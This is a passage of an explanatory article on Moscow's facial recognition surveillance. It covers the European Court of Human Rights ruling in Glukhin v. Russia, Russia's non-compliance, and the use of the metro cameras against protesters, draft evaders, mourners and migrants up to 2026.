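Police reports in the judgment show that on 24 August the metro police's anti-extremism unit recorded finding a picture of the protest while monitoring the internet. It saved screenshots from a public Telegram channel and obtained camera footage from two stations. By 26 August it had Glukhin's name and home address. Officers went to his home at about 10 a.m. on 30 August, but he was out, and police arrested him at a metro station about an hour later. Glukhin said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

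Russian law allows a person to protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow district court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, then about €283. On appeal he argued that police may use operational-search activities only for crimes, and that his offence was administrative. Moscow City Court upheld the fine and said it was irrelevant that his protest was peaceful. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 31 January 2020, several months before Popova and Milov did.

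### How the Court inferred facial recognition

No document in the case stated that police had used facial recognition on Glukhin. Russian law did not require the police to record its use or tell him about it, so he had little chance of proving it. The European Court of Human Rights therefore relied on circumstantial evidence and considered two searches separately.

The first facial recognition search would have identified Glukhin from pictures on Telegram. The pictures contained no information identifying him, yet police had his name in less than two days, and their report did not explain how. The Russian courts had dismissed his challenge to the police's methods without examining it properly. The European Court of Human Rights asked the Russian government about facial recognition and received no comment. It also took account of the many similar cases in OVD-Info's study of Moscow protests.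 An acquaintance or informer could have recognised Glukhin, but the government never suggested this.

The second alleged use of facial recognition was a live search that found Glukhin in the metro. The Court relied on his account of what the officers said and on the government's citation of Decree No. 410, which requires metro stations to have video systems that detect and identify "target persons". The Court read this citation as an implicit admission that police had used live facial recognition.

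The evidence for a live search for Glukhin is weaker. The government said he was not on any list of wanted persons, although OVD-Info writes that the authorities had earlier said he was. Even if he was not on a list, a live search remains possible, because a system can search for people who are not formally wanted. Police later told Moscow courts that Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, had flagged people for taking part in rallies.

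The legal scholars Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez consider this reasoning one of the judgment's main achievements. They argue in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* that people could hardly challenge secret surveillance if courts demanded direct proof of it.

### The two violations

On 4 July 2023 the Court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, and Article 8, which protects private life.

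The Article 10 ruling concerned the arrest and the fine. The Court doubted that anyone could have foreseen which objects the notification rule covered, but it did not base its decision on that doubt. Glukhin had blocked no traffic, damaged nothing and threatened nobody. The Russian courts had considered only the need to punish a breach of the rules, and the Court held that this was not enough to justify penalising a peaceful protest.

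Under Article 8, the Court first asked whether the police had a legal basis. It agreed with Glukhin that the law on operational-search activities did not provide one, because that law covers only crimes, but it accepted that the Code of Administrative Offences, the Police Act and Decree No. 410 together did. Still, it had "strong doubts" about the quality of these rules. The exception for the administration of justice seemed to permit facial recognition in any court proceedings, however trivial the offence.

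The Court said the law lacked necessary limits on when police could use facial recognition, for what purposes and against whom, as well as rules on sensitive data such as political opinions. The government had also not pointed to any procedure for authorising a search or for examining and storing the results, any supervision, or any remedy for the person concerned. The Court said such safeguards are needed even more when the search is live.

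The Court found a violation because the measures were not "necessary in a democratic society". It assumed in Russia's favour that the police had aimed to prevent crime, and it acknowledged that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques. However, it considered both searches highly intrusive and said that live recognition needs the strongest justification. The police had run the searches over a minor offence, on a man whose data revealed his political views. The Court found no "pressing social need" for either search and warned that such methods could discourage other people from protesting.

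It awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, out of the €15,000 he had claimed, and €6,400 for legal costs.

In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights treated its ruling in Glukhin's case as settled law. *Galkin and Others v. Russia* covers 18 applicants, including Yuliya Sheveleva, who complained that police had used facial recognition to identify her at a rally for Navalny in Yekaterinburg. The Court cited the Glukhin ruling to find a violation, without a new analysis, and awarded her €5,000 for all her complaints together. The principle therefore also applies outside Moscow and to people protesting in groups.

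### Whether the Court asked the right question

The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case, called the ruling "groundbreaking" in *European Court of Human Rights*. Several legal scholars were less satisfied. The Court had expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general, and ruled only on whether its use on Glukhin was. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) objects that the Court never examined whether the technology is inherently incompatible with the right to private life, and suggests that this silence may even count against a ban.

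Monika Zalnieriute (2023), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, accuses the Court of "procedural fetishism", by which she means a focus on missing safeguards that diverts attention from whether a government should have such power at all. She argues that asking for better rules implies that mass surveillance is acceptable once those rules exist. She also suspects that the Court was strict because the defendant was Russia. In a 2021 judgment on Britain, she notes, it accepted mass surveillance in principle and criticised only the safeguards.

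For people like Glukhin, the ruling comes close to the substantive limit that Zalnieriute wants. The Court had doubts about the quality of Russian law, but it found a violation because police had no pressing need to use facial recognition on a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. A warrant or a deletion schedule would not have created that need. The Court also had only one man's complaint to decide, on facts that the government had barely discussed.

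A law can restrict whom police put on a watchlist, but live cameras must still scan everyone who passes to find those people. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez argue that the Court's demand for rules on who may be targeted therefore makes sense for archive searches but much less for live ones. The judgment also does not specify which crimes would be serious enough to justify scanning a whole station. Popova and Milov raised the issue more directly in their application, because they complained as members of a scanned crowd whom police had not singled out.

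### Russia's refusal to comply

Russia stopped being a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, almost ten months before the judgment. The Court could still decide the case because Article 58 keeps a departing state responsible for what it did while it was a party, and police had arrested Glukhin in 2019. The Russian government submitted arguments at first but stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022. The Court held that it could decide a case even if the state stopped taking part.

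By then Russia had already decided not to carry out Strasbourg judgments issued after 15 March 2022. The upper house of parliament approved bills to that effect on 8 June, according to Interfax's *Federation Council votes for bills allowing Russia not to fulfill ECHR judgments* (2022), and President Vladimir Putin signed them three days later. Older awards could still be paid until the end of the year, in roubles and only into Russian bank accounts. In *Retroactively depriving Russian citizens of the right to international protection*, Moscow lawyer Sergey Okhotin said the changes retroactively deprived Russians of international protection.

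In March 2023, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the execution of judgments, deplored Russia's refusal and said that the duty to pay applicants was unconditional, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia law targets International Criminal Court* (2023). The Glukhin judgment became final on 4 October 2023, which gave Russia until early January 2024 to pay. Russian law rules out payment, and none appears to have been reported.

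The Court is still working through the older cases. In 2025 it delivered 156 judgments against Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them (European Court of Human Rights, 2026).

By the end of 2022, people whom police had detained in the metro to keep them from protests had filed 18 lawsuits in Russian courts with OVD-Info's help. They asked judges to declare the detentions and the use of the Sfera facial recognition system unlawful. As of August 2023, they had lost every first-instance ruling known to OVD-Info.

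The lawsuits produced evidence that had rarely appeared in protest cases. Two officers testified that on 22 August 2022 a Sfera operator texted them that a woman on the system's list for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. Her record included a fine for "discrediting" the army. Another officer described an alert at 19:44 on 30 September about a man who had been on the system's list since 21 September. Police detained him on a platform at 19:46. But Moscow's transport department refused to disclose the legal status of people on Sfera's lists and said the plaintiffs were trying to expose how its security technology worked.

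The woman can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights because police detained her while Russia was bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The man was detained two weeks after the Convention ceased to apply to Russia, so he cannot apply. OVD-Info plans to take later cases to United Nations bodies.

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind states, not the companies that supply the software. The US, the EU and Britain have imposed sanctions on one of them, the Belarusian company Synesis.

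## Draft evaders, mourners and migrants, 2022–2026

From the autumn of 2022, Moscow police also used facial recognition to find men for the army. Some were reservists, men with earlier service or training whom the state could call back under the partial mobilisation that Putin announced on 21 September 2022. Others were conscripts, younger men who owe a year of compulsory service. The army officially does not send conscripts to fight in Ukraine, but officers press many of them to sign open-ended contracts as professional soldiers, which can take them to the front within a month.

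### Reservists in the autumn of 2022

On 26 October 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that police had detained at least seven men in the previous month after the city's system flagged them as "draft dodgers". Police took them to a station and then to an enlistment office. Officials released some as ineligible and told at least two to go to the front. The seven cases came from BBC Russian and Telegram channels, so the count depends on the accuracy of those reports.

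Roskomsvoboda documented two more cases, both of people who had taken part in protests. Police tried to serve draft papers on a man Roskomsvoboda called Andrey after the metro's system flagged him. The system also flagged Yulia Zhivtsova, the activist with the "no to war" tattoo, as a draftee by mistake. If it used a police photo from her earlier detention, as she said, the software matched her face correctly and the mistake was in the list, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented it.

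Human Rights Watch suggested that protesters might become convenient targets for the draft because police already had their pictures. Two cases are too few to show that this happened systematically.

### What the draft office confirmed

In April 2023 Maxim Loktev, Moscow's chief enlistment officer, confirmed that the enlistment offices were using the cameras. He said conscripts failed to report mainly because they did not live at their registered addresses and never received the summons, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). The city's "video monitoring systems" were helping to find out where they lived, he said, and employers and universities were also passing on information. He told the state agency TASS that notifying a man would "not be difficult" once the office had his address, Kyiv Post reported.

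Loktev described something close to an archive search, which could show the apartment block where a conscript slept, rather than a live search that sends police to a metro platform. He confirmed that the cameras helped the draft office, but not that names from the draft register are added to a watchlist.

The reason he gave is now much weaker, because officials no longer need an address to serve a draft notice. Under amendments that parliament passed that same month, a summons counts as delivered once it appears on the state services portal, Gosuslugi, even if the man never reads it. From that day he may not leave Russia, and after three weeks he can lose his driving licence and the right to take out loans or sell property. By autumn 2025 Moscow was issuing draft notices only in electronic form, but officials still had to bring in the men who ignored them.

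A lawyer for Peace Plea, a group that helps people avoid the draft, said in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) that changes to the law in 2023 had given police the right to track down conscripts using phone bills, camera footage, and health and education databases. The lawyer concluded that the camera search was, "sadly", legal. Enlistment offices break the rules more clearly afterwards, when they put a man through a medical examination, a draft commission hearing and dispatch to the army in one day. Ivan Chuvilyaev of Get Lost (Idite Lesom), an anti-war group that helps men avoid service, considered such one-day conscription a more serious problem than the stop in the metro.

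### Conscripts stopped in the metro

Accounts of metro detentions become more frequent from late 2024. A young bank worker told AFP, in a report that Kyiv Post carried in 2026, that he had avoided the metro for weeks because of the cameras. One Friday, heavy traffic forced him to take it to visit his mother. At the next station, he said, two officers entered his carriage and detained him for draft evasion, and within three days he was in a military unit near Moscow. Police also boarded a train to detain a man on his way to work, and told him that the enlistment office had put him on a wanted list. He had papers proving that his eyesight exempted him, and they let him go, but he still had to attend another medical.

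Officers who walk up to one passenger in a full train have probably received an alert. In the 2022 lawsuits, police described approaching passengers this way after alerts from Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system. There is no such testimony in these two cases, and police could have tracked a phone instead. In a third case, police detained a student named Artyom in the metro without giving a reason, although he was entitled to a student deferral and had a mental health exemption. The draft office sent him to a psychiatric hospital for a consultation and eventually deferred his service.

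Quotas help explain cases like Artyom's. In 2025 the Defence Ministry planned to call up 295,000 men, and a human rights lawyer told the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, that enlistment offices involve the police when they struggle to fill their share. An office short of recruits has a reason to bring in men with valid exemptions as well as those who are hiding. In Moscow, police seem to have relied largely on lists. According to the EUAA's *4.2.6. Conscription quotas and raids*, groups that help conscripts said that police worked from lists in spring 2025, whereas in autumn 2024 they had picked up men at random. The same groups said police had identified most of the detained men through cameras and caught them in the metro, or had found them at home or at work. This is the broadest claim about the cameras' role in the draft, but it doesn't give separate figures for men caught through cameras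 and men found at home or at work.

In the best-known case, on 18 October 2025, a 19-year-old who was contesting his draft order went to meet his girlfriend at Timiryazevskaya metro station, and police detained him at once. The Civil Alliance of Russia, a rights group helping him, had told him to stay out of the metro. It had already filed an out-of-court appeal and was preparing to go to court. Police took him to the conscript assembly point on Ugreshskaya Street, where officials were allegedly forcing him to undergo a medical examination, according to The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders*. He told the group by phone that the centre was holding about 20 other men whom police had caught the same way.

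The group's head, Oleg Filatchev, said that when a man challenges his draft order, the local enlistment office marks him in government databases as if he were evading service. The cameras then flag him automatically, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). If that is right, using a legal remedy puts a man on the watchlist. The explanation fits what happened, and the group's earlier warning suggests that it knew of similar detentions. But neither outlet cited a police record of the alert or a document showing how the data reach the cameras. Such evidence is hard to obtain because officials reportedly refused to let lawyers see clients at Ugreshskaya Street, even lawyers with a notarised power of attorney.

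A staff member of Get Lost, another group working with conscripts, said in April 2025 that nobody knew whether the cameras picked out men who had ignored a summons. By October the group was itself reporting detentions at Kievskaya, Barrikadnaya and several other stations.

In October 2026 the detentions resumed on a larger scale. RFE/RL reported that rights groups counted about 50 detentions they considered illegal in Moscow and St Petersburg that month. Get Lost received six reports from Moscow between 13 and 21 October, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. Police seized two men near a metro station, one of them medically exempt because of a metal plate in his leg, and took a student from the door of his flat. In the metro they stopped young men, checked their passports and made them unlock their phones and open Gosuslugi. An officer acting on an alert would already have a name,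 so these checks look more like stops based on age and sex than on facial recognition.

### How many cases rest on a face match

These reports describe ten individual cases that somebody specifically blamed on facial recognition: the seven men of 2022, Roskomsvoboda's two and the 19-year-old. All ten are known from press reports or from accounts by the people concerned and their helpers, not from a published police record. Including the other 20 or so people at Ugreshskaya Street would triple the number, but they are known only from one phone call.

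The larger totals cover men whom police took by any method. Conscription School, a legal aid project, collected testimony from 77 Moscow men about the autumn 2024 draft, including one taken at a public services centre. More than 40 of the 77 ended up in the army despite illness or a deferment. By early December 2024, four groups had received 217 reports of forced conscription, according to The New Times' *The human rights project «Conscription School» published a report on «forced conscription»* (2025). These figures show that forced conscription was common, but not how much of it involved facial recognition. The ten individual cases are almost certainly an undercount, since men in a closed assembly point have little chance to tell anyone how police found them.

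### Mourners at Navalny's funeral

Police also continued to look for people after political gatherings, though far fewer cases are known than in 2021. Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024, and mourners filled the streets around his funeral in Moscow on 1 March. Police detained several of them over the following days, reportedly after identifying them from surveillance cameras or videos posted online, according to EUAA's *1.4. Surveillance of the population*. Facial recognition may not have been used in every case, because an officer can recognise a known activist in an online video without software.

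It is unclear whether political use of the cameras has declined since the 363 detentions that followed the April 2021 rally. OVD-Info's total of at least 595 known uses against dissenters dates from August 2023, seven months before Navalny's funeral. Large unauthorised rallies have also become rare since the invasion of Ukraine, so police have fewer crowds to search.

The published remarks from the EUAA's interview with OVD-Info on 21 October 2025 concern Russia's borders. OVD-Info's representative said that border guards "seem to have some kind of databases and lists", though the group does not know what is in them, and that returning travellers with an activist background can be at risk. Two days later an unnamed human rights lawyer told the agency that facial recognition and the large camera networks had made surveillance in Russia largely automatic. This is an informed opinion, but the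 lawyer gave no new cases from Moscow.

### The migrant raid of August 2026

In late August 2026 the Interior Ministry's migration service announced that police had detained about 140 foreigners within a few hours at a Moscow metro station. All were on the "register of controlled persons", a state list of foreigners without the right to stay, and would be fined and expelled. The ministry credited a new "special-purpose system" installed at airports and railway stations and on city and river transport, Vesti.ru reported on 29 August. The ministry planned to carry out such raids regularly.

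The ministry statement quoted by Vesti.ru did not name facial recognition. The next day, the newspaper Argumenty Nedeli wrote that a camera had read faces in the crowd and that police had detained anyone it identified as in the country illegally. The newspaper cited a Telegram channel and quoted the ministry only on the "newest means" of finding foreigners.

Facial recognition is still the most likely explanation. The register gives police a ready-made watchlist, and the ministry named places where cameras photograph people at close range. Three weeks before the raid, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, had said that 11 other regions were introducing the capital's biometric control system, which covers migrants' entry into the country and their movements within a region, according to the city channel Moskva 24. The number of detentions is weak evidence, however, because police can detain many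 people without facial recognition. Eleven days earlier, Vesti.ru had reported that police caught more than 130 people in a raid on a factory outside Moscow, where officers can close the gates and check everyone's papers.

The raid would widen the purpose of the metro's system. In 2021 the metro's head of security said the system searched only for people listed as wanted. The foreigners on the register need not be suspected of any crime, and a passenger who resembles one of them could end up at a police station because of a false match. St Petersburg has reportedly gone further. By August 2025 about 50,000 of its cameras had software that classifies people by apparent ethnicity, without needing a watchlist. City officials want to use it to monitor gatherings of immigrants.

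### The authorities' case

Officials defend the cameras mainly by citing how many wanted people they help to catch. On 5 August 2026 Sobyanin said police had used Sfera to detain more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in the past year, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. He was then heading the election list of the ruling party, United Russia. On 26 November he put the number of wanted people detained since 2021 at more than 18,600 and said more than 2,300 missing people had been found, the city news agency Moskva reported.

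The two figures are compatible only if they cover different areas. Sobyanin said in August that Sfera now operates in 60 regions, so the 30,000 is a national total. The 18,600 probably covers Moscow alone, since he gave that figure while presenting the city's own services. It averages a little over 3,000 detentions a year. Even if all 18,600 had taken place in the past year, more than 11,000 of the 30,000 would have been outside Moscow.

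Sobyanin called the 30,000 "criminals", but a wanted person may be a suspect whom no court has convicted. He did not say how many were wanted for violence and how many for evading the draft or criticising the war, nor how many other passengers police had stopped by mistake. Still, the cameras have a real benefit, because no patrol officer can remember thousands of faces, and without cameras police would have to stop passengers at random to find a fugitive in a metro that carries millions. A system that flags only listed people could spare everyone else a document check. It can also help find a lost child or a confused elderly person, which few critics would want to give up. Police could do all this without putting protesters, or men who are appealing against a draft order, on the watchlist.

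The claims about falling crime are much harder to assess. In August, according to the Moskva agency, Sobyanin said car thefts, robberies and flat burglaries had fallen "tens of times" over. He gave the police most of the credit but said they could not have managed in a city of Moscow's size without new technology. On 26 November he repeated the claim to Putin at AI Journey, an annual artificial intelligence conference, and called the cameras fundamental to the city's security. Lenta.ru reported that Putin replied, "It really helps, it's true." Three days later Vesti.ru quoted Sobyanin as saying there were now 60 times fewer flat burglaries.

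He gave no starting year for that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras could explain. Most of Moscow's cameras gained facial recognition only in the winter of 2019–20, so it can have contributed little to any fall before then, although ordinary cameras may have helped. Better locks and car immobilisers, less cash in people's homes and routine police work could all have reduced the same crimes. Neither Sobyanin nor Putin cited research that separates the cameras' effect from these other causes. Researchers could test for that effect by comparing crime in regions that adopted Sfera early with crime in regions that adopted it later. They would need consistent crime figures and the date each region switched the system on.

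### The network in 2026

Moscow's network now has nearly 300,000 cameras, almost twice the 160,000 that officials reported in 2019. Anton Frolov, a director of the surveillance company RVi Group, told Regions.ru in August 2026 that it had more than 287,000, and the Kyiv Post gave a rounded figure of 300,000 in June. Neither figure comes from the city government. Frolov said the city's data centre runs about 30 algorithms on the footage, some of which look for fights, falls or abandoned objects and do not need to identify people.

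It is unclear how many of the cameras recognise faces. In July 2024 the news site Eurasianet, citing the Ministry of Digital Development, reported that Moscow had about 230,000 cameras and that a third of them were connected to facial recognition. That would be roughly 77,000, fewer than the 105,000 The Moscow Times reported in early 2020. The city is unlikely to have disconnected tens of thousands of cameras while expanding the network, so the two figures probably measure different things, or one is wrong.

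In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that a surveillance system in Moscow had been shut down. The system protects Putin and senior aides and is separate from the city's cameras, though some outlets confused the two. *Kremlin Restricts Putin CCTV System After Fears AI Could Reveal Leader Movements* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that engineers cut the system off from the internet and then switched it back on. The Kremlin feared that foreign intelligence services could use AI to reconstruct officials' movements from the footage.
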